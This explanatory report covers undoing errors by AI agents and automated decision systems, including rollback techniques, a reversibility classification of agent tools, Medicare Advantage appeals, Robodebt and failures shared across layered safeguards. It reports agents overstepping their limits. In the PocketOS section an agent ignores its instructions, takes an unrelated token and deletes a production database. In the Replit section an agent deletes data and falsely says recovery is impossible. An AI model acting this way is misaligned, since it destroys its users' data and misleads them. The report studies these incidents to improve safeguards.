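Restoring an earlier version prevents new errors but doesn't undo the effects of old ones. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, that didn't reverse the impulsive decisions users had already made with its encouragement. The old version also has to work under current conditions. Knight Capital's staff spread a fault to seven more servers by returning them to their earlier code. A more ordinary problem is that the new version may have marked some claims "partly approved", a status the old version can't read, so those claims would get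 stuck.

Restoring data can destroy correct work. During the same two days, the claims system made almost 2 million correct decisions. If the agency restores its whole database from before the fault, it repairs 200 records but erases all those correct decisions. It would do better to find the 200 in its logs and correct only those. Before correcting them, it should put the old version of the system back, or the faulty one will damage the data again.

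An organization can restore its records only as far back as its oldest remaining backup. Railway, a cloud company, says its customers can schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups, which it keeps for 6, 27 and 89 days respectively. If a fault damages records for ten days before anyone notices, every daily backup contains some of the damage, and the newest clean weekly backup is between 10 and 17 days old. If the fault goes unnoticed for more than 89 days, no clean backup remains.

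### When exact restoration is possible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a way to judge in advance whether an AI agent's action can be undone. Exact restoration has three requirements:

- The earlier state is on record in full.
- Whoever has to undo the action already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

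A detailed log often meets only the first requirement. It may list every customer address that an agent deleted, but the agent may have no permission to restore them.

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each. They also compiled a registry of ratings for 536 tools that 20 programs offer to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The table gives their counts and an example for each class.

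| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested policy | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database table | Act alone | 333 (62%) |
| R1, restorable | The action meets all three requirements | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user | 31 (6%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action leads to an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Booking a refundable flight | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3%) |
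| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time | 39 (7%) |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall or make up for the effect | Emailing a confidential file to an outsider | Never act alone | 115 (21%) |

The classes describe whether people can reverse an effect, not how bad it is. A wrong payment may be compensable and still cause someone serious hardship, while permanently losing a worthless file hardly matters. Designers therefore also need to estimate severity.

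If the ratings are right, 57% of the tools that change anything can have irreversible effects. But the ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, though for 139 of these he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. His ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools, and he put 67 of the other 73 in a less reversible class than the registry did. He agreed with only one of the 31 tools rated restorable in the registry being in that class.

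Waghmare and Sufi say this 51% match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because the review was not independent and sometimes relied on different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change. That is fair, but the disagreement still matters because the two sets of ratings differ most in the restorable class, where an agent may change something without asking. An organization that used the classes would have to test on its own systems whether it can restore what each such action changes.

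The existing labels on these tools are not a good substitute. The protocol lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but has no label for an effect that a further action can offset. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

### Later edits, sent emails and leaked secrets

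An agent's edit to a private file can be harder to reverse once a colleague has changed the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo such an edit, each on four versions of a small text file.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Remove only the agent's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Works | Works | Works |
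| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Refuses and leaves the file alone | Works and keeps the colleague's work |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Refuses and leaves the file alone | Refuses and leaves the file alone |

The last method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file to work out who changed what. If the agent's change and a later one affect the same line, a person has to decide what the line should contain, because software can't determine that.

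Restoring the saved copy can erase later work and still pass a test that checks only whether the file matches the original. The researchers saw the same problem when they undid an agent's creation of a database table after somebody had added a row to it. The database returned exactly to its earlier condition, but the new row was lost. A good test of a rollback must therefore also check whether later work survived.

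An undo command that usually works can fail in particular circumstances. In Git, a program that keeps versions of code, a common command undoes the latest saved change. If a colleague has saved a change since the agent did, the command removes the colleague's change from the history and leaves the agent's in place. Reopening a closed browser tab does not always restore unsaved text either. In the tests, Chromium and Firefox recovered it from a simple form but Safari did not, and none of the three recovered it from a more elaborate editor. These were small tests on cases the researchers chose, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

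Nobody can reverse a sent email in this sense, because the recipient may have read it. A correction may compensate adequately for giving the wrong meeting time, but not for revealing a colleague's salary. A designer can have the system hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. Canceling an email during that time restores the earlier state exactly, because nobody outside has seen it, but every correct email also arrives ten minutes late.

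Leaking a secret is also irreversible, but the owner can sometimes make the secret worthless. If an agent publishes a password on a public website, removing the page doesn't help once a stranger has copied the password. Changing the password prevents further use but doesn't undo what the stranger has already done, so speed matters. Nothing the hospital does later can make a leaked medical record useless, because the patient can't change their diagnosis.

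### A trip that fails halfway

Many tasks combine changes to an organization's own data with effects elsewhere. Suppose an AI assistant books a work trip for $900. The team's travel budget is $2,000, and the assistant proceeds as follows:

1. It reserves $900 in the company's database, which leaves $1,100 in the budget.
2. It books a flight for $500. The airline charges $50 for a cancellation.
3. It books a hotel for $300, with free cancellation.
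4. It tries to rent a car for $100, but no cars are left, and the traveler can't reach the site without one.

The assistant now has to clean up, and three techniques do different parts of the work.

An undo log records the old value before each change to a database. In the first step, the assistant would record that the budget was $2,000. To undo the change, a program reads the log backward and restores each value. But if a colleague has since spent $200, restoring $2,000 would erase that expense. Recording "reserved $900" is safer, because the program can then add $900 back without affecting the colleague's expense. The assistant should confirm that the log entry exists before it changes anything.

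A checkpoint is a saved copy of the assistant's working state, including its plan and the steps it has completed. If the assistant crashes after booking the hotel, it can load the latest checkpoint and go on to book the car without starting again. But loading a checkpoint from before it booked the flight doesn't cancel the flight, and only makes the assistant behave as if it had never booked one. Loading a checkpoint also doesn't correct a bad plan, which is why restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied.

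A compensating transaction is a new action that offsets a completed one. Each outside booking has its own, such as canceling the hotel or canceling the flight. The assistant normally runs these in the reverse order of the original steps because later steps may depend on earlier ones. It cancels the hotel for free, cancels the flight for a $450 refund and returns $850 to the budget. The team loses $50. Database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this method in 1987 and called such a sequence of steps a saga. SagaLLM, a 2025 system that Waghmare and Sufi cite, applies the method to plans that several AI agents carry out together.

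Compensation can also fail. If the airline's website is down, the assistant has to record that the cancellation is still outstanding and try again later. After several failures, it should tell a person, who can call the airline before the refund deadline.

The order of the bookings affects the cost. If one trip in ten fails because no car is available, the cancellation fees average $5 per trip. The assistant avoids these fees if it reserves the car first and can cancel it for free. In general, an agent should start with the steps that are most likely to fail and cheapest to reverse, and leave the most expensive commitments until last. The exception is a step that can't wait, such as buying the last seat on the only flight.

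### Paying twice after a restoration

Checkpoints can also create new errors. Suppose the assistant saves a checkpoint, pays $500 for the flight and crashes before it saves another. When it restarts from the checkpoint, its records show no payment, so it pays for the flight again.

To prevent this, the assistant needs a record of the effects it has already released, and the record must be somewhere that a restoration doesn't reach. It works in three steps:

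1. Before paying, the assistant writes in the record that it is about to pay for the flight on trip 417.
2. It sends the payment with a fixed identifier, such as "417-flight". Many payment companies accept each identifier only once, so they would ignore a repeated request.
3. When the company confirms the payment, the assistant adds the confirmation to the record.

After a restoration, the assistant checks this record before it acts on any outside system. If it finds a confirmation, it skips the payment. If it finds only the first entry, the payment may already have gone through, so it has to ask the payment company before trying again.

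Language models make this harder because they may not repeat a step in the same way. After the restart, the assistant might choose a different airline, which has no record of the identifier and would accept the payment. The identifier must belong to the step in the plan, and the software that runs the agent must check its own record before it lets any payment through. Waghmare and Sufi describe ACRFence, a 2026 system that records irreversible effects for a similar purpose and uses the record to restrict what a restored agent can retry.

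The same mistake can be far more expensive when an organization restores a whole database. Suppose the claims agency restores last night's backup at noon. The 500,000 claims it decided that morning now look undecided, and the system starts processing them again. If half of them led to payments of $1,000 each, the agency would pay out $250 million a second time.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

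If an agent's actions are easy to undo, a person may not have to approve them in advance. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind in *GOEX*, arguing that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it. For example, a user who asks an agent to sort a folder of photos can see at once whether the result is right, but may not understand the script that sorted them.

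GoEX, the software Patil and colleagues built, lets the agent act and gives the user a way to undo the result. A user can also make a task all or nothing, so that if one step fails, the software returns everything to its starting point. Keeping a copy of every earlier state would take a lot of storage, so they suggest grouping actions and saving the state once per group. Where a service offers no way to undo an action, the software can sometimes create one, for example by copying an email before the agent deletes it. Where it can't, they suggest limiting what the agent is allowed to do, such as letting it read email but not send it.

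The proposal avoids the repeated approval prompts that coding agents produce, but it moves the human check to a point where some of the harm may already have happened. One of the paper's examples of an undo is deleting a message from Slack, a workplace chat service. By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, deleting the message no longer counts as restoration once an outsider has read it. Even with a private file, the user has to check it before a colleague builds on the mistake. So the method suits work that stays private for a while, such as a draft or a separate copy of some code.

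Researchers have done little to develop rollback for agents since then. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 (6%) offered any form of rollback. Those 27 include methods for correcting an agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world. The last is the hardest, and Ding and colleagues say that almost certainly fewer than 27 works offer it.

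The survey identifies a problem that product developers also face. Agents often summarize what they have stored, and correcting the original may not correct the summary. For instance, if an AI medical assistant records the wrong allergy, a doctor may correct the entry while last week's summary still contains the mistake. The survey covers research papers and is not exhaustive, so it doesn't show how many commercial products can undo an agent's actions.

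### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. In April 2026 the company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and it hosted its database on Railway.

According to a post by the company's founder (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a credential. It looked for another credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume (roughly equivalent to a disk) that held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

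Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete data. He says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice clear. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that this token gave access to far more than the task required.

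The backups were little help because Railway stored them with the volume. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Such backups can reverse a bad edit inside the database, but not the loss of the volume. The most recent copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* date the deletion to April 24. Crane's post fits this date, since it describes a Friday afternoon, the day after an April 23 announcement by Railway.

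Railway recovered the database, probably in full. Crane wrote on April 27 that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data" back, though that claim comes from the company whose service deleted it. Techzine, however, reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months, and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* mentions "significant data loss". Both match the situation over the weekend, when PocketOS was running on the old copy.

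It is less clear how Railway recovered the data. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for emergencies such as a fire. He doesn't say which copy the company used, or how it combined the recovered data with the changes PocketOS's customers had made since Friday.

The recovery took about three days. Part of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed somebody else was already working on the case, according to a Railway spokeswoman (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether recovery was possible.

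In the meantime, people arrived to collect cars on Saturday and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from emails, calendars and the records of Stripe, a payment company. The restore had returned PocketOS's database to its state three months earlier but left outside records unchanged, so Stripe was still charging some newer customers who no longer existed in the database. This is the reverse of the travel assistant's double payment.

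By Waghmare and Sufi's criteria, the deletion was at best hard to recover. A copy existed, but PocketOS couldn't restore it without Railway's help. By Saturday other people had acted on the missing data, so the recovery came too late to undo all the harm.

Railway has since changed the command the agent used so that it waits 48 hours before deleting anything. The company's website already had this delay, but the agent had bypassed the website. At $25 per terabyte per month, storing a terabyte for two more days costs less than $2. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion within those 48 hours, which is likely for a database that a business uses every day but less likely for an archive that staff open once a year.

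### Replit and DataTalks.Club

Two similar incidents ended with the data restored. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's assistant when it deleted his production database. He wrote that the assistant told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and it worked.

The other case involved Alexey Grigorev, founder of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. Chandler reports that Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website on the same infrastructure as the course platform. The agent created duplicates by mistake, tried to delete them and also deleted the platform's entire production database. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, restored the data within 24 hours after Grigorev paid for faster support.

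| | Replit | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | July 2025 | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Who restored the data | The user | AWS | Railway |
| What complicated the recovery | The assistant wrongly said it was impossible | The user needed a higher level of support | The support request went unanswered |
| Main technical change afterwards | Separate databases for testing and production | More backups, daily tests of restoration, protection against deletion | A 48-hour delay before deletion |

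When their data was deleted, none of the owners knew whether they could get it back. Lemkin could find out immediately because he had the authority to run the restoration himself. The other two had to wait for a cloud company, and a small customer has little influence over how long that takes.

A backup may be incomplete or unreadable, and the owner learns this only by restoring it. Grigorev's daily tests reveal such failures sooner. If the claims agency tests its backups once a year, a failure will go unnoticed for six months on average, compared with half a day if it tests them daily.

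Three incidents can't show how often such recoveries succeed. Public accounts may understate failures, because people who lost data permanently may be less willing to describe it, or overstate them, because those stories may attract more attention than successful recoveries.

### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from its service for outside developers. Its model Claude judged from context whether each one was irreversible. The sample dates from late 2025 and early 2026.

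The sample is so large that chance has little effect on the result, but classification errors by Claude could change it. If Claude misclassified a net 1 call in 200, the true share could be as low as 0.3% or as high as 1.3%. Anthropic compared the classifications with internal data where it could, but its privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the sampled calls. Claude also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests, and it often lacked information about backups, which can determine whether a deletion is permanent.

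Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. A coding agent may edit files hundreds of times in one task, and each edit counts separately, so the sample contains many small, reversible actions. Agents that mostly write to customers or move money would have a higher share of irreversible actions. The many small edits may also explain why Anthropic's estimate is so far below the 21% of tools that Waghmare and Sufi's registry lists as irreversible. Anthropic counts actions, while the registry figure counts tools, however rarely agents use them.

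A small share of actions can still account for most of the harm. Suppose agents make mistakes equally often in both kinds of action, and a mistake costs $10 if the action is reversible and $10,000 if it isn't. Then the irreversible actions account for

(0.008 × 10,000) ÷ (0.008 × 10,000 + 0.992 × 10) = 89%

of the expected harm. They account for more than half whenever a mistake in an irreversible action costs more than 124 times as much as one in a reversible action. Anthropic makes a related point about the riskiest actions in its sample, which are rare but can have serious consequences after a single error.

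The chance of an irreversible action also grows with the length of a task. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible and they occurred independently, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that was irreversible. In reality they probably cluster, since an agent that writes to one customer is likely to write to others. Many tasks would therefore contain none, and some would contain dozens.

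Because so few actions are irreversible, an agent that asked for approval only before those actions would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions, which leaves the user time to review each request properly. But the software must recognize irreversible actions in advance, and it can't do so from the command alone. The request that deleted PocketOS's database had a valid token and the same form as a request to delete an empty test volume.

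## Appeals and compensation for wrong decisions about people

In June 2019 a US insurer refused a CT scan that an 81-year-old patient's doctors wanted to see how far her cancer had spread. Her doctor appealed, and the insurer approved the scan five weeks after the original request. The US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General, describes the case in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). Although the insurer could easily reverse its decision, it couldn't undo the delay.

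Wrong decisions can also do lasting damage to a person's reputation. The police can release someone they wrongly arrested, but neighbors who saw the arrest may never learn that it was a mistake.

An appeal is a human review that the affected person requests after a decision has taken effect. It costs an organization much less than reviewing every decision beforehand, because few people appeal. Appeals lower expected harm only if the person learns of the decision and can contest it, the reviewer corrects it, and the correction comes before most of the harm is done.

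### Why successful appeals may repair little

The effect of appeals depends on two rates:

share of wrong decisions repaired = share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose the claims agency wrongly refuses 100 people, 10 of them appeal, and 9 of those win. The agency has corrected 9% of its errors. Even if winning restored everything a claimant had lost, $182,000 of the $200,000 of harm in the original example would remain.

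The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of how often an agency is wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Twelve people appeal, and nine of them, all wrongly refused, win. The success rate is 75%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong. If 500 of the refusals had been wrong and the same 12 people had appealed with the same results, the success rate would still be 75%, but the agency would have corrected less than 2% of its errors. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate. But some people with equally strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know that they can.

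### Denials in Medicare Advantage

More than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older and disabled people, belong to private Medicare Advantage plans. These plans require doctors to get approval in advance for many expensive services. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed. Insurers thus fully or partly overturned about 380,000 denials, while about 3.6 million were never appealed.

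The table adds June 2024 figures for care after a hospital stay. They come from two reports that the Inspector General published in June 2026, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, and from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

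| Service | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

Appeals about nursing facilities succeeded more than twice as often as those about rehabilitation, but the shares of all denials reversed were fairly close because people appealed nursing facility denials less often. The success rate for rehabilitation appeals ranged from 14% at one insurer to 86% at another. Even successful appeals took time, and KFF reports that the initial denials delayed care by five to six days on average.

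The last column doesn't give the share of wrong denials that insurers reversed, because many of the denials were correct. Estimating that share requires checking a random sample that includes denials nobody appealed. The Inspector General did this for its 2022 report, in which coding experts and doctors examined 247 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). In 2.8% of all denials, the request met the rules and the insurer approved it within three months.

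Insurers corrected only about a fifth of the wrong denials in three months. They reversed every wrong denial in the sample that somebody appealed, and nearly all of those left uncorrected were ones that nobody appealed. The estimate is rough because the sample contained few reversals.

In the same year, more than 80% of all Medicare Advantage appeals succeeded, which is about six times the actual error rate. KFF points out that some requests may at first have lacked the necessary documents, so the insurer could have been right both to deny them and to approve them later. Insurers also have a reason to grant appeals, because any denial they uphold automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public quality rating.

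KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests at those companies, so it doesn't establish a decline from the earlier 80.7%. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate what share of all denials they reversed.

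Insurers use AI to review some requests, but none of these figures show which denials involved AI. They are evidence of how well appeals correct wrong decisions, but not of how often AI makes them. KFF describes a bill in Congress that would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny with the help of AI.

### Robodebt

An Australian government program known as Robodebt made hundreds of thousands of people responsible for correcting its errors. Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than machine learning, but an agency could repeat most of the program's mistakes with an AI model because they were mistakes in how officials used the output.

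The Robodebt program looked for people who had received too much in benefits since the 2010–11 financial year. Where it had no better information, it spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. But the law bases benefits on what people earn in each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, concluded that this income averaging was inaccurate and unlawful.

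Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing, then has no income for the other half and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The student has received the right amount, but averaging assumes an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$50. The program calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,850 that the student doesn't owe. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the inquiry, made the general point in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes steady earnings, which many people on benefits, particularly students, don't have.

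The government had also removed most of the human checks. Previously, staff examined mismatches in income records and could ask employers for details before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to demand these documents itself and gave people few ways to find out why they had a debt. This made people less likely to contest a wrong debt, or to succeed if they did. Meanwhile, the government could send debt collectors or take the money from people's tax refunds, as Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) describes.

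| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | A pilot begins |
| End of 2016 | The program faces heavy public criticism |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averaged income alone |
| 2020 | It cancels every debt that relied on averaging, even in part, and pays most of the refunds |
| September 2022 | It pays about A$112 million under a first court settlement |
| June 2026 | A court approves a further A$475 million |
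| October 2026 to March 2027 | Expected payments to people who choose a fixed sum |
| From mid-2028 | Expected payments to people who choose an individual assessment |

Some recipients won individual appeals from 2017 onward, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor applied them to everyone else's debts. It kept using averaging for nearly three years after criticism became widespread. Correcting one case on appeal does little to fix a faulty rule if the agency can treat the result as an exception.

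Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government has reimbursed more than A$720 million, Law Society Journal reports. The first settlement added roughly the interest people could have earned on the money they had repaid, as Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* explains. It did not account for what the inquiry later uncovered, according to SBS, and the recipients' lawyers appealed it in 2024.

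The A$475 million in the new settlement is compensation for harm. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that only eligible people who registered by May 15, 2026, can receive a share. About 125,000 people registered, Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the average is about A$3,800 each. Fewer than a third of the people with unlawful debts registered, though not all of those people were necessarily eligible. The 2020 cancellation, by contrast, covered every averaged debt, whether or not anyone had complained.

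No payment can repair the worst harm. Some people went without food or died by suicide, according to the Deniliquin Pastoral Times article *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The newspaper puts the program's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the total debts it raised.

### Designs that ask less of the person

A notice that gives the specific reason for a decision helps people judge whether to appeal. If a Robodebt letter had read "we assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each of these fortnights", many recipients could have spotted the mistake immediately. Such a notice is easy to produce if the system already records its reasons. A general phrase such as "not medically necessary" is much less useful, because a doctor can't tell from it which fact to dispute. Since January 1, 2026, US insurers have had to give specific reasons when they deny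 advance approval, according to California Insider's *Medicare Advantage denials hit six-year high*. It's too early to say whether more people now appeal.

An agency can also keep paying a benefit until it has decided the appeal. This prevents much of the harm that a later refund can't repair, but some of the money goes to people who aren't entitled to it. Continuing payment is worthwhile when

share of appeals that succeed × harm from going without > share that fail × payments the agency can't recover

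Suppose an agency keeps paying a benefit of $1,000 a month during appeals, which take two months, and can't recover the money from people who lose. If 75% of appeals succeed, the agency loses an average of $500 per appeal. Continued payment is then worth it if two months without the money would do someone entitled to the benefit more than about $670 of harm. But continued payment may attract weaker appeals. If the success rate fell to 25%, the harm would have to exceed $6,000.

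The US Supreme Court has drawn a similar distinction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it required a hearing before a state could stop welfare payments, because recipients might have nothing else to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those benefits don't depend on financial need. The court weighed the person's interest, the risk of an error and the value of extra safeguards against the cost to the government.

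Continued payment doesn't help new applicants, who have no payment to continue. They may benefit more if a refused appeal goes to an independent reviewer automatically. Medicare Advantage has this rule, while Medicaid plans (for people on low incomes) and the insurance marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act don't. In 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplaces. KFF notes that the Inspector General has suggested that insurers examine appeals more carefully when they know an outside reviewer may check their decisions. The three groups differ in age, health and the services they need, so the comparison is only weak evidence for the rule.

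Once an organization has found one error, it can search for other cases with the same cause. The Inspector General's 2022 report describes an insurer that wrongly denied a $108 claim for physical therapy because its software had confused the provider's tax numbers. The insurer discovered the error only when the Inspector General asked about the claim, and then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other providers. In the report's sample, insurers reversed about 35% of wrongly denied payments within three months. At that rate, without a search, only 57 of the 164 providers would have had their claims paid in that time. Such a search takes little work if the logs record which rule or model version produced each decision.

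An insurer could go further and have an independent reviewer re-examine every denial that nobody appeals. At the 2019 error rate, about one in nine of these would be wrong. If the reviewer needs half an hour per denial, costs $100 an hour and recognizes every error, finding each wrong denial costs about $460. That is far less than the average of $16,000 Medicare paid for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, but more than the $365 price of a hand MRI in the Inspector General's sample. But refusing a service can do more harm than its price suggests. In the MRI case, the reviewing doctors warned that a delay could make the injury worse.

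### Rights to contest and to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone, if the effects are legal or similarly significant (Article 22). It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when the person has explicitly consented or when a law authorizes them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In the third, the authorizing law must provide suitable safeguards, so a benefit claimant's rights may depend on national law.

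Organizations may try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve each output. The EU's Court of Justice limited this workaround in 2023, when it ruled that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers people who face a significant decision based on the output of most types of high-risk system and believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization that made the decision must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't entitle anyone to a new decision. The right depends on the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems, so people probably can't make much use of it before December 2027.

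The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI is meant to exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 22 of the GDPR covers simple formulas as well as neural networks. Neither article requires an organization to keep paying during an appeal or to look for other people affected by the same error.

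## Combining safeguards that can fail together

Appeals, like every other safeguard, let some harm through, so designers usually combine several measures. If two checks each miss 10% of errors, independently of each other, together they miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. A third such check would reduce this to 0.1%.

This arithmetic works only if the checks fail independently. In general,

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

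If the errors that get past the first check are also hard for the second to catch, the second check may miss far more than 10% of them. A second check lowers expected harm only if it catches a useful share of what the first lets through, no likely event disables both, and people don't respond by taking more risk than it removes.

### Joint misses among the 1,053 testers

Anthropic published enough counts from its experiment with 1,053 testers to show how often a person and the classifier missed the same dangerous command.

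| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the tester had 110 misses in common, or 10.4% of commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. Adding a tester to the classifier would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. This is calculated from the counts, and Anthropic did not test the combination. People might review a command less carefully if they knew a classifier had already passed it, or more carefully if they saw fewer prompts.

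The gain was small mainly because the testers caught so little. Even if the testers and the classifier had missed commands independently, their joint miss rate would have been 9.5%. But their misses probably do overlap. Testers stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap that chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. This evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. The overlap may arise because a command that looks harmless in writing is hard for anyone to catch from its text.

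Better reviewers would help much more than the testers did. If reviewers caught 60% of what the classifier missed, the joint miss rate would fall to 4.4%.

### Common causes

A common cause is a single event or flaw that disables several safeguards at once. PocketOS lost its database and its backups together because both were on the same volume. In San Francisco, one power cut knocked out the traffic lights, multiplied the requests from Waymo's cars and disrupted the mobile network that carried those requests.

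Adding checks helps less when a single cause can make them all fail. Suppose each check misses 10% of errors, and 2% of all errors come from a cause that defeats every check. At least 2% of errors will then get through, however many checks the system has.

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
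| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

Adding more checks cannot bring the rate below 2%. With two checks in place, adding a third lowers it from 2.7% to 2.1%, while removing the shared cause instead would lower it to 0.7%.

The fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on December 11, 2005, shows how safeguards can seem more numerous than they are. A tank being filled with petrol had three alarms for rising levels and a separate switch to shut off the flow. According to the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, all three alarms relied on one gauge, which stuck at 3:05 am, so none of them sounded. The switch needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position. The installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off, so the switch didn't work either. Over 250,000 litres of petrol escaped before the vapour exploded,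 injuring more than 40 people.

Suppose each alarm and the switch would fail one time in ten. If these four safeguards were independent, they would all fail together one time in 10,000. Because the alarms shared a gauge, the chance was 1 in 100, and because the switch was inoperable, it rose to 1 in 10. The gauge had also stuck several times since August, and neither the site's managers nor its contractors had responded effectively.

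### When a layer counts as independent

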